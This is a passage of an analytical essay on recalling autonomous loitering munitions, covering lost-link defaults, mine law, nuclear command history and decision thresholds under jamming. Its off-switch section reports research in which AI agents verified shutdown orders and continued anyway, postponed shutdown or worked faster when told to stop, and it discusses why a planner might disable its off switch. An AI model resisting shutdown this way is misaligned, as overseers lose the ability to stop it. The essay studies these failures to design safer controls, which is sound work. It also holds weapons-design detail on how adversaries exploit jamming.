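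Designers also have to decide what happens to a permission after someone has used it. According to War on the Rocks, the American nuclear command and control system stays ready for additional strikes after the president's first strike order instead of locking again, which raises the danger of an unauthorised launch just when leaders are trying to control escalation. An order to resume after a hold should expire once used, so that it doesn't also cancel the next hold.

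### When only some of the group changes

Even when a link works well, some munitions in a group may receive a change or cancellation while others miss it. If each of twelve munitions has a 95% chance of receiving a message, the chance that all of them receive it is only 54%, assuming failures are independent. Sending the message twice raises that to 97%.

When an order restricts the assignment, each munition should apply it immediately without waiting for the others, because restricting some of them is better than restricting none. If the commander removes early-warning radars from the target list and only nine of the twelve munitions receive the order, three can still attack those radars instead of twelve.

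An order that grants new permissions needs more care. Suppose six munitions search the northern half of the area and six the southern half, and the commander wants them to swap. If only the northern six receive the order, all twelve end up in the south, where they may attack the same radar while the north goes unsearched. To avoid this, the operators can send the change in two stages. Each munition first stores the new limits and reports that it has them. Once all twelve have reported, the operators send a second message that puts the new limits into effect. A munition may not receive that message, so the order should define what it does in that case. Continuing under whichever limits are narrower is usually safest.

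The law offers little help with this kind of coordination. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, examined forty legal and policy instruments on AI and found that only seven contained binding requirements that it be possible to stop a system. None fully set out how to coordinate a stop or when operation may resume. Perez also warns that stopping a system at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. In the example, that could happen if planning software on the ground assigned the same radars to a new group of munitions after the first twelve had turned back.

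### The off-switch game

The twelve munitions comply with a recall because their software allows nothing else, but an AI system that plans its own actions might find a way to avoid complying. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when such a system would have a reason to let people stop it.

The model has a robot and a human. The robot can act immediately and bypass the off switch, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human can switch it off or let it proceed. The action is worth U to the human, and U may be negative.

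| Robot's choice | The human presses the switch | The human does not |
|---|---|---|
| Act immediately | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A robot whose only reward is 10 points for finishing its task gets 10 if it acts immediately. If it waits for the human to decide, it gets 10 if the human allows the action and nothing if the human presses the off switch. Waiting is therefore never better, and it is worse whenever the human might press the switch. This gives the robot a reason to disable the switch even if nobody programmed it to protect itself.

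A robot has reason to keep its off switch working if its goal is to benefit the human and it is unsure what the human wants. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that an attack has a value of 10 and a 20% chance that its value is −30, because a ceasefire may have begun. Attacking immediately has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If the human knows the true value and chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human blocks the attack if a ceasefire has begun. Keeping the switch raises the expected value by 6 because the robot can use what the human knows.

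That advantage shrinks if people make mistakes. If the human makes the wrong choice equally often in both cases, the robot in this calculation should still wait as long as the human is wrong less than about 43% of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the attack is good, it should wait only if that error rate is below about 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more realistic model, in which people err mostly when little is at stake, but the pattern is similar. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a later version of the game and also finds that, with a fallible human, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

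Designers cannot solve this just by making the robot very unsure about U, because it would then be less useful. The result also assumes that asking the human has no downside, that the game has a single round, and that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide for itself, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge.

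Another assumption is that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the human knows which of two operating systems the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which one the code was written for. A mismatch does little harm with the older code but crashes the computer with the newer code. If the assistant always asks first, the best average payoff is 1. If it runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, the average is 1.75. Even a perfectly rational human therefore does better, on average, with an assistant that sometimes acts without giving the human a chance to stop it.

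A commander might know about a ceasefire while the planning system detects which radars are transmitting. Garber and colleagues studied a similar situation and found that if the system can pass on everything it observes, it can safely leave the decision to the human. But in some cases, giving the human more information, though not all of it, made the system defer less.

The most serious objection for weapons concerns errors in the robot's goal. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) gave the robot a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. In half of the cases with an error, the robot ignored the order to shut down and the human lost 50 points. These cases alone lowered the average result by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the human could gain at most. When Carey hard-coded the robot to obey the order, the human had a strategy with an average gain of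 0.9 points. Carey concluded that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small verified module working correctly, because people need the mechanism most when the rest of the system is wrong.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot obeys less than it should if its model of what people want leaves out something the human cares about. A planning system with no representation of a ceasefire would have this problem.

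### Present weapons and planning agents

The game barely applies to present loitering munitions, because their rule-based programs do not compare the value of obeying with the value of attacking. Whether a recall works depends on the keys, the link and the mode logic.

The game is more relevant to AI agents that plan operations or assign targets, although today's language models don't calculate payoffs like the robot in it. In their main experiment, Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests on seven models, all with a signature check available. The models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests, depending on the set of tasks. Some confirmed that a request was genuine and continued anyway. In the recorded sessions of real software developers, 61% of the failures came after a successful check. One agent verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its work was "complete and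 unsubmitted". Another was ordered to stop because the budget was nearly exhausted, and took this as a reason to work faster. A military planning agent with the same tendency might respond to an approaching ceasefire by bringing attacks forward.

These were programming tasks, and on two of the three sets the researchers did not execute the agents' commands, so the rates cannot predict how a military system would behave. But the results show that authentication solves only part of the problem. On those two sets, most of the agents that failed to stop issued their next command without refusing or asking for a delay, so an operator who watched only for refusals would have missed them.

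For now, the safer design keeps the planning agent from deciding whether to obey a recall. A small, separate program would hold the recall logic and pass the agent's orders to the munitions. After a recall, it would block every new assignment until an authorised person lifted the block. But Carey found that a faulty robot may avoid the state in which its switch works if it can, even if it is hard-coded to obey in that state. The separate program must therefore be the agent's only route to the weapons, and the agent must be unable to change it.

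## Choosing what the weapon does when communications fail or conditions deteriorate

In the original example, jamming has already cut the command link when the ceasefire begins, so no recall can reach the munitions. Each one follows the lost-link default that the planners chose before launch.

The software first needs a way to tell that the link has failed, because a quiet radio may only mean that nobody has anything to send. Designers can use a heartbeat, a short signal that the control station repeats automatically, say every ten seconds. If none arrives for 60 seconds, the software treats the link as lost. A shorter limit would trigger the default whenever a hill briefly blocked the signal, while a longer one would let the munitions keep searching under old orders, adding 0.2 weapon-hours across the twelve for each extra minute. A heartbeat is weaker than the confirmations in a renewable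 assignment because it shows only that the transmitter works, not that anyone still wants the attack.

The software also cannot tell why the heartbeat stopped. Jamming, a broken receiver and a destroyed headquarters all produce the same silence.

### Five defaults

Governments want their nuclear weapons always to work when a legitimate leader orders an attack, and never to go off by accident or without authority. War on the Rocks credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never" dilemma. Many measures that serve one aim endanger the other. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third demand, civilian control, which can make the dilemma worse.

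Planners face the same trade-off when they choose a lost-link default for a conventional weapon. The table lists the defaults in order, from the one closest to "always" to the one closest to "never".

| Default | What it protects | What it costs | How an adversary could exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | The mission, even under heavy jamming | Nobody can withdraw the assignment before it expires | Draw attacks with decoys, or jam to keep a recall from arriving |
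| Attack only targets a human already chose | Everything that no human has approved | New targets escape, and approvals go out of date | Jam before operators approve anything |
| Hold | The choice between resuming and recalling | Fuel and time | Jam to pause the attack, then shoot at the circling aircraft |
| Return | The weapon, and people in the target area | Fuel for the journey, and some risk to the launching side | Follow the aircraft home, or mislead its navigation |
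| Become harmless | People in the target area | The weapon and the rest of its mission | Use one jammer to eliminate the whole group |

If the twelve munitions continue, the exposure after the ceasefire is the full 30 weapon-hours. An enemy officer who opposed the ceasefire could keep the jammers on so that the attacks continued and the truce collapsed.

The default could limit the munitions to targets that a human has already chosen, a rule the Pentagon applied to some semi-autonomous weapons in 2012. If operators had approved three individual radars before the jamming began, the munitions could destroy at most three radars after the ceasefire instead of twelve. The default would not protect those three, because the operators had already approved them. The software must also be able to recognise a particular radar. If a truck-mounted radar drives away and another of the same model parks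 in its place, a munition that checks only the location and the type of signal will attack the wrong one.

Holding keeps both options open, but only while fuel lasts, so planners need a second default for when it runs low. They can also choose where the munitions hold. Jamming from the ground usually weakens with distance, so a munition that flies 20 km back towards its launch site may regain the link. At 30 m/s the trip takes 11 minutes, and the munition needs another 11 to return if it is ordered to resume.

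Returning is standard for reconnaissance drones, but it is harder for loitering munitions, some of which cannot land. Even a munition that can land brings a live warhead back over friendly troops. It must also reserve fuel for the flight back. If the landing place is 54 km away, each munition must reserve 30 minutes of fuel, so the group loses 6 of its 48 weapon-hours of searching even when the link never fails.

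A munition can make itself harmless by disarming its warhead, crashing somewhere safe, or both. This default protects best against an unwanted attack, but it is also the easiest for an enemy to exploit, since the launching side could lose all twelve aircraft to a minute or so of jamming.

### What jamming has changed in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has pushed designers towards weapons that keep working without a link to their operators. CSIS estimated in July 2026 that drones carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, and reported that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. In one common arrangement, the operator picks a target on the video screen, and the software can then steer the drone to that target without a link over the last few hundred metres, where low altitude and nearby jammers often break the connection.

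Other attacks have relied more on planning before launch. On June 1, 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian bomber bases with drones it had smuggled into Russia on trucks. The service said that some of the drones lost their signal and completed the mission along pre-planned routes with the help of AI. Russia also launches long-range drones, including about 5,300 of the Shahed type in October 2025 alone, by CSIS's count. Many drones of this type fly to coordinates entered before launch, so they need no link to reach their targets.

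Some units have avoided the problem by flying drones that unwind an optical fibre behind them. Radio jamming does not affect the fibre, so the operator stays in control until impact. This method would not work for the twelve munitions, because each may fly 432 km while circling over the same area.

Americans for Responsible Innovation calls lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, but argues that they are also a reason against it, because the risk of an unintended attack or an escalation is highest when nobody can recall a weapon.

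The Ukrainian evidence supports letting a weapon continue without a link on short flights. A small drone that flies its last 20 seconds without one leaves a government almost no time to change its mind. Applying the same default to a munition with two and a half hours of fuel is a much larger commitment, and the small drones' success is little help in judging whether it is wise.

### What the law on mines requires

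Mines were the first widely used weapons that attacked without an operator, and governments have already negotiated rules for what happens when the people who laid them lose control of them.

The oldest rule is in the eighth Hague Convention of 1907, which forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour of their user losing control of them. An anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose, and a torpedo must become harmless when it misses its target.

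This rule for drifting mines is effectively a lost-link default, because the time limit starts when control is lost. If the twelve munitions followed it and lost their link just before the ceasefire, they could search for another hour, which would reduce the exposure from 30 weapon-hours to 12. The drafters were more lenient with mines that stayed anchored, requiring belligerents only to do their utmost to make those mines harmless within a limited time, and to announce the danger zones once they stopped watching them. The rule for drifting mines is the better comparison for a loitering munition, because both move.

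The convention has other weaknesses as a precedent. It covers only contact mines and applies only if every belligerent has joined it. Countries whose mines did not yet meet the standard only had to convert them "as soon as possible". According to the legal article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law.

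*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a later treaty on land mines under the same weapons convention as the Geneva talks, sets numerical limits that engineers can test. Anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, artillery or similar means must self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than 10% of activated mines may fail to do so. Each mine must also have a back-up that deactivates it when a component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted, so that no more than one in a thousand activated mines still works after 120 days. If exactly 10% fail to self-destruct, the back-up may fail in only one in a hundred of those.

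The chance of at least one failure rises with the number of munitions. If each of the twelve had a 10% chance of failing to disarm itself, the chance of at least one failure would be 72%, assuming the failures were independent. With a failure rate of one in a thousand, it would be about 1%. The munitions would therefore benefit from the treaty's approach, which adds a simple back-up that works differently from the main mechanism. Running out of fuel is a partial back-up because it stops the aircraft, but the wreck may still explode unless the fuze also loses power.

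The protocol is looser on other remotely delivered mines, such as those designed to destroy vehicles. It requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", with a back-up designed to stop the mine working when it "no longer serves the military purpose" for which it was laid. That is close to what a ceasefire requires, but a mine cannot check whether it still serves that purpose. In practice an engineer has to use a timer instead, and the timer won't disable the mine any sooner if peace comes early. The protocol's periods of 30 and 120 days are also far too long for a weapon that could restart a war in minutes.

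### Bombers that turned back without an order

In the late 1950s, the US Air Force feared that a surprise attack would destroy its bombers on the ground, but launching them on a false warning could have started a war. Its answer was a procedure called "Fail Safe", described in the Air Force's *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*. Before take-off, crews learned the point on their route at which they had to turn back if they had not received a "go" word. According to Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent*, this point varied with every mission, and a crew ordered to proceed still had to check the order with its base.

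In tests, the "go" word reached 95% of the aircraft. In a real war, the other 5% would have turned back by default. If the twelve munitions needed a similar message before they could start attacking, and each had the same 95% chance of receiving it, the launching side would lose the use of 0.6 munitions on average. That loss seems small, but the test result does not predict how a link would perform under heavy jamming.

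The memorandum contrasts the bombers with missiles, which nobody could turn back, so the Air Force did not want to launch them on a doubtful warning. It said the bombers could be put in the air "without the slightest risk" if the alarm proved false. This was too optimistic, because the default guarded against an unwanted attack but not against accidents. B-52s on airborne alert crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and Thule in Greenland in 1968, contaminating both sites. A safe default can also make people more willing to launch. From March 1, 1958, the head of Strategic Air Command had instructions to launch the alert force automatically in a defence emergency.

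According to the National Security Archive, a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, an exercise from September to December 1958 kept B-52s continuously in the air and sent them frequent radio messages that needed no reply. A different form of message would have sent the crews into combat. The regular messages worked much like a heartbeat signal, letting crews tell whether headquarters had no new orders or the radio had stopped working.

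### Orders for a government that cannot answer

The turn-back rule favours "never", while other nuclear arrangements favour "always" because a government that orders its forces to stand down when they lose contact gives an enemy a reason to cut its communications first.

From the late 1950s, American presidents gave some senior commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if there was no time to reach the president or the president was dead. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven commanders held this authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. They list three advantages: an enemy gains less by cutting communications, the advance instructions serve as the missing order and so keep the action legal, and the president can take back control if communications return. Delegating in advance is also much cheaper than building communications that could survive anything. But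 a commander who can act alone must hold everything needed to issue a valid order, so no lock can stop that commander from issuing an unauthorised one.

Advance instructions can also be too crude. One American plan called, in certain circumstances, for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president had been killed or could not be found. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. Until then, the president's death or disappearance could have led the United States to destroy a country that had not attacked.

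Feaver and Geers consider advance authority easier to justify for defensive weapons, which have only a short time to be effective and mostly explode over friendly territory. The same reasoning supports letting a ship's guns keep firing at incoming missiles after the ship loses contact with headquarters. It gives little support for letting munitions that search enemy territory for hours keep attacking after they lose contact.

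As historians usually describe the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", leaders had to activate it during a crisis. Sensors then monitored for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil while the system checked its links to the high command. If there were explosions and the links had failed, authority passed to a small crew in a protected bunker, who could launch rockets that would broadcast firing orders to the surviving missiles. Accounts differ on how much discretion the crew had and on whether a fully automatic version ever existed. Perimeter's designers required activation by leaders and physical evidence of an attack, as well as lost communications, before authority passed to the crew.

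Britain relies on a submarine commander to judge whether an attack has destroyed the government. Each new prime minister handwrites letters of instruction for the country's ballistic missile submarines, and each boat carries one in a safe. The commander opens it only after concluding that the government is gone. The options reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an ally's forces. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unread so that an enemy cannot plan around their contents.

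These "letters of last resort" are a lost-link default that a person carries out. Before opening the safe, the commander is supposed to check for several signs that the country has been destroyed, reportedly including the absence of BBC Radio 4 broadcasts. A munition has no such check unless someone builds one in. Its default is also harder to keep secret, because an enemy can jam one munition and watch what it does.

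### The submarine B-59

A person cut off from communications can also misjudge the situation badly, as may have happened aboard the Soviet submarine B-59 on October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. B-59 was one of four diesel submarines sailing for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) reports that the captains had oral instructions to use the torpedo if an American attack holed the hull.

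Three days earlier, the US Navy had issued a procedure for making submarines surface, in which its ships would drop four or five harmless explosive charges as a signal. The State Department sent the procedure to Moscow, but the Soviet commanders said decades later that they had never received it. Peace News states that the message reached B-59 before it dived on October 25. Even if it did, a crew inside the hull could hardly tell a practice charge from a real one.

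The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, he describes compartments at 45 to 50°C, officers fainting from bad air, and about four hours of explosions close to the hull. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach the General Staff. Orlov recalls him ordering the nuclear torpedo readied and shouting, "Maybe the war has already started up there." After consulting the political officer and Vasili Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, Savitsky decided to surface instead.

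Whether Savitsky gave that order is disputed. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe he would have given it. Orlov himself thought an accident was a greater danger than a deliberate launch.

In another version, the worst moment came after the submarine surfaced. Arkhipov gave his only known public account in 1997, and the National Security Archive (2022) published it in English. He described aircraft 20 to 30 metres above the conning tower, searchlights and more than 300 cannon shells. He said the glare blinded Savitsky, who could have dived and assumed that war had begun. Arkhipov did not mention an order to use a nuclear weapon. But Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said in 2012 that Savitsky had called for an urgent dive and for the nuclear torpedo. In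 Ketov's account, a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo officer.

Two members of B-59's crew, Anatoly Leonenko and Viktor Mikhailov, also remembered an order given on the surface. According to Peace News's summary of a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, they also remembered an earlier order given underwater, which supports Orlov's account. But nobody who described an order on the surface had witnessed the exchange on the tower.

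The accounts agree that Savitsky had instructions for what to do if attacked, no contact with Moscow, and evidence that fitted either an attack or a signal. In Ketov's version, the danger passed because someone saw new evidence, the American lights, and could still stop the order. A munition that continues by default when it loses its link has no second observer to notice such evidence and nothing like the blocked stairway to delay it.

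### The two generals problem

The two generals problem limits how far a commander can avoid relying on defaults by exchanging messages before the link fails completely.

Two armies camp on opposite sides of a valley held by their enemy. They win only if they attack together, and their messengers may be captured on the way. The first general sends "attack at dawn" but will not attack without knowing that the message arrived. The second sends an acknowledgement, then needs to know that it arrived, and so on.

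No finite exchange of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together. Suppose one could, and take the exchange that needs the fewest messages. Whoever sends the last message cannot know whether it arrived, so the sender must attack either way. The other general must also attack whether or not it arrives, or the plan could fail. The last message is therefore unnecessary, so a shorter exchange would have worked, which contradicts the assumption. This leaves only an exchange with no messages, and the generals cannot coordinate without communicating.

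A recall is easier to coordinate than a joint attack because one message that gets through is enough to stop the munition, whether or not headquarters receives its reply. But the commander has no guarantee that both ends will have the same information about what happened. If the acknowledgement is lost, the munition may be harmless while headquarters still has to treat it as dangerous. A government that promised the other side proof that all its weapons had stopped might be unable to provide it because a reply never arrived.

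Giving permission that expires at a set time avoids the problem, because headquarters and the munition both have that time in advance. If each munition's permission ends at minute 120, headquarters can know it has ended without receiving a reply, provided the clock and the software work.

### Repeating the recall

Repetition cannot provide certainty, but it can make failure unlikely. Suppose each attempt to reach a munition succeeds with probability 0.2, and all attempts are independent. One munition misses ten attempts in a row with probability 0.8 to the power of 10, or 0.11, so it receives at least one with probability 0.89. For all twelve to receive one, this has to happen twelve times, which gives:

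chance of reaching all twelve = (1 − 0.8ⁿ)¹², where n is the number of attempts

| Attempts | Chance of reaching one munition | Chance of reaching all twelve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | Almost 0 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.985 |

At one attempt every ten seconds, 30 attempts take five minutes. On these figures, a commander with a poor link should simply keep sending.

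The figures are far too optimistic under jamming. A jammer that blocks one attempt is probably still running ten seconds later, so the next attempt tends to fail too. It may also cover the whole area, in which case all twelve munitions miss the same messages.

A simple alternative has the same average success rate of 0.2. There is a 50% chance that the jammer blocks everything for the whole five minutes, and a 50% chance that it is weak enough for each attempt to succeed with probability 0.4. The chance of reaching all twelve munitions is then about 0.46 after ten attempts and 0.50 after thirty, and further attempts in those five minutes cannot raise it above 0.50.

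If a jammer is blocking the link, repeating the same attempt to reach the munitions will not help. The operators need methods that are unlikely to all fail for the same reason, such as using a satellite, another frequency or a relay aircraft on the far side of the area. Waiting can also help if the jammer has to move or shut down. A default that sends the munitions to hold farther from the jammer makes all of these more likely to work.

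### How long to continue in silence

Planners can choose between continuing and stopping by comparing what a wanted attack gains with what an unwanted one costs. Let B be the benefit of an attack the commander still wants, H the harm of one the commander no longer wants, and p the chance that the commander has withdrawn the order. If stopping counts as zero, then:

expected value of continuing = (1 − p) × B − p × H

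This is positive when B is greater than p × (B + H). The munition should therefore continue only if:

p < B ÷ (B + H)

If an unwanted attack does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the munition should stop once the chance of withdrawal reaches 25%. If the ratio is 19 to 1, which is plausible when an unwanted attack might restart a war, the threshold is 5%.

The software cannot estimate p by itself, but planners can turn the threshold into a timer. If they expect a constant hourly chance that the government will withdraw the order, p grows the longer the munition cannot receive a recall.

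| Hourly chance of withdrawal | Time to reach a 25% threshold | Time to reach a 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 hours 44 minutes | 29 minutes |
| 40% | 34 minutes | 6 minutes |

The timer should start a few minutes before the last moment a recall could have arrived, because the staff may already have been preparing one when the link failed.

The calculation also shows what planners assume when they let a munition continue until its fuel runs out. With a 40% hourly chance of withdrawal, p reaches 72% after 150 minutes without contact. Continuing to the end then makes sense only if an unwanted attack does less than 39% as much harm as a wanted one does good. Few commanders would accept that assumption during ceasefire talks.

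B and H are judgements, and reasonable officers could disagree about them by a factor of ten. They also change during a mission. For example, B is higher while the munitions are protecting crewed aircraft, because stopping then may lead to deaths. The formula also treats each attack separately, although the first unwanted attack alone could destroy a ceasefire. Twelve munitions with the same timer all create that risk at once, so planners should consider the whole group when they set H.

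The formula also needs correcting because it gives stopping a value of zero, although a munition that holds can still attack if the link returns. If B is 10, H is 30 and holding is worth 4, continuing is better only when 10 − 40p is greater than 4, so the threshold for stopping falls from 25% to 15%.

For the twelve munitions, planners might combine the defaults. Until the air raid ends at minute 80, the munitions continue their mission even if they lose contact, because the aircraft depend on them. After that, they stop attacking as soon as the software declares the link lost, fly 20 km towards the launch site and hold there for 30 minutes. If no order arrives, they crash in a safe area with their warheads disarmed. When the jamming starts just before minute 90, the 12 munitions can keep attacking for one minute before the software declares the link lost, an exposure of 0.2 weapon-hours,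 although a dive already under way could still destroy a radar after that. The enemy can end the mission with about 40 minutes of jamming, but only after the raid, when the mission matters less.

### Onboard monitors

A munition may need to stop its attack because of a lost link, failed sensors, drifting navigation, or conditions that nobody tested. An onboard monitor, a separate piece of software, checks for such problems and suspends the attack when it finds one. It has to act without the operator, since a warning can't reach the operator when the link is down.

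Monitors work by comparing measurements with limits that engineers set in advance. The following checks would suit the twelve munitions:

| What the monitor checks | Sign of trouble | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | The satellite position disagrees with the aircraft's motion sensors | Hold, and do not use satellite navigation to return |
| Radar receiver | A built-in test signal produces the wrong reading | Disarm the warhead and leave the area |
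| Clock | Two clocks on board disagree | End the assignment at the earlier time |
| Surroundings | Far more radar signals than in any test | Hold |

The weapon's response has to depend on what has failed. For example, a munition with faulty navigation could crash in a town while trying to reach a safe area.

A monitor can sometimes restrict a mission instead of stopping it. Suppose an enemy jams satellite navigation and the munition's estimate of its position drifts by up to 1 km per hour. The software can keep attacking but stay inside the boundary by at least the maximum drift so far. After an hour, the 40 by 25 km area shrinks to 38 by 23 km, a loss of 13%. After two and a half hours it is 35 by 20 km, a loss of 30%. An enemy therefore gains much less from jamming than it would under a rule that forbids all attacks when satellite navigation fails.

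Monitoring the surroundings is the hardest part, particularly when machine learning identifies the targets. Americans for Responsible Innovation gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would perform poorly on images of Russia or Germany. Such a model can assign high confidence to a wrong identification, and the group argues that neither the operator nor the system can flag the error in real time. That may be too pessimistic, since separate checks on the incoming data can catch some unfamiliar conditions. But the risk of confident errors is a good reason not to use the model's own confidence scores for monitoring. Older rule-based munitions are easier to check, because engineers can list the signals the munitions are meant to recognise and test the software on signals just outside that set.

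Every monitor also raises false alarms. If each munition had a 5% chance per hour of suspending its mission unnecessarily, about two of the twelve would do so during a four-hour flight. Commanders who lose weapons this way will want looser limits, and an enemy who learns the limits can try to trigger them. Looser limits reduce false alarms but lead to more attacks in untested conditions, so the choice again depends on B and H.

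A monitor would not detect the ceasefire itself, because the sensors, navigation and clock would all be working normally at minute 90.

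## Deciding whether to withdraw when the adversary's intentions are unclear

Only people can find out whether there is a ceasefire, and their information may be doubtful. Suppose the jamming starts to fade at minute 92, so some messages probably reach the twelve munitions. A news agency has reported a ceasefire, but headquarters has not confirmed it. At minute 95, an enemy radar in the assigned area begins to transmit. The commander has to decide whether to recall the munitions, let them continue or do something in between.

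That decision depends on whether the ceasefire report is true, whether the radar crew's act is hostile, and whether the assignment still serves its purpose. These questions are easy to confuse. Even if the report is true, the crew may be hostile because it hasn't heard about the ceasefire. The crew may also be harmless when the report is false, for example if it is testing its equipment.

The purpose is often the easiest of the three to check, because it depends mostly on the launching side. If the munitions were protecting an air raid and the last aircraft landed at minute 80, they have little left to do, and the commander can recall them without knowing what the enemy intends. If aircraft are still over enemy territory, the commander also has to judge the report and the radar.

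### What an alarm is worth

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the enemy will attack on a given night. A warning system detects 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 5% of quiet nights. In 10,000 such nights there would be 100 attacks, which set off 95 alarms, and 9,900 quiet nights, which set off 495. Only 95 of the 590 alarms are real:

chance of attack after an alarm = (0.01 × 0.95) ÷ (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.16

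Although the warning system is right 95% of the time, the chance of an attack when it sounds an alarm is only 16%, because nights without an attack are much more common than nights with one. A second sensor with the same error rates can help a great deal, but only if its errors have different causes.

| Evidence | Chance of attack |
|---|---|
| One alarm | 16% |
| Alarms from two independent sensors | 78% |
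| One alarm, while an independent second sensor shows nothing | 1% |
| Two alarms, when half of all false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors | 26% |
| Two displays showing data from the same sensor | 16% |

The result also depends heavily on the starting estimate. If intelligence officers had put the chance of attack at 10% beforehand, a single alarm would raise it to 68%. Similarly, if negotiators were close to a deal and the commander put the chance of a ceasefire that night at 20%, a ceasefire report with the same error rates as the alarm would raise it to 83%. A news report of a ceasefire during talks can therefore be more credible than an expensive sensor's warning of a surprise attack.

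*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) uses declassified documents to reconstruct a shared fault in American command centres. At about 2:25 a.m. on June 3, 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command showed two incoming missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, a display at the Pentagon also showed 200 missiles. Both displays took their numbers from the North American air defence command, NORAD, where a faulty chip was putting stray 2s into the outgoing messages, so the Pentagon display only appeared to confirm the first alarm.

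Officers at both centres could also see data directly from some of the satellites and radars, which showed no attack. NORAD gave the all-clear within about three minutes, yet the alert lasted 33 minutes and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The officers' starting estimate of the probability of an attack should have been very low, because in 1979 and 1980 between 1,500 and 2,000 events a year led the command centres to hold a conference call, and none was an attack.

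### The USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence officers had warned of one around July 4, and Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas. After Iraq attacked the USS Stark in 1987, the US government also made clear to captains that they did not have to wait for someone to shoot at them. The table follows the timeline in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), with distances in nautical miles.

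| Local time | What the ship's recordings show | What people in the control room believed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | An aircraft 47 miles away, sending a civilian code | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy", following standing procedure |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, climbing, civilian code only | An operator reports a military code linked to Iranian F-14s |
| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet, climbing | The ship reports an F-14. One officer calls out that it may be an airliner, and the captain raises a hand to acknowledge this |
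| 10:22 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet, climbing | The aircraft has not answered warnings. The captain had planned to fire at this distance but waits, because the crew has detected no fighter radar |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet, climbing | Soon afterwards, an operator reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet, climbing | The captain fires two missiles |

The military code probably came from another aircraft that was on the ground. The operator had selected the airliner on the screen, but for about 90 seconds the equipment kept reading codes from the area around the airport.

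The reported descent is harder to explain, because the airliner never descended. Navy medical experts suggested that an operator who was sure a fighter was attacking might unconsciously reject data that did not fit. Three others in the control room supported the operator's report, but the investigators could not establish whether they had concluded independently that the aircraft was descending. If they had only heard it over the internal network, their support added little to the evidence.

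Senior officers disagreed about how much this error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it would have been decisive.

Crowe told reporters that the captain, Will Rogers, never received the clear evidence he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*. So the airliner had to prove its innocence, mainly by answering the radio or turning away. But the investigators thought its pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were for. Silence is weak evidence of an attack when harmless aircraft are often silent too. If attackers ignore warnings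 95% of the time and airliners 60%, silence raises a 16% chance of attack to only 23%.

The right starting estimate for the chance of an airliner was not obvious either. In the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 contacts, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. An officer who started from those figures would hardly consider an airliner. But more than 1,000 commercial flights crossed the Gulf each week, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day, including Flight 655, which was running 27 minutes late.

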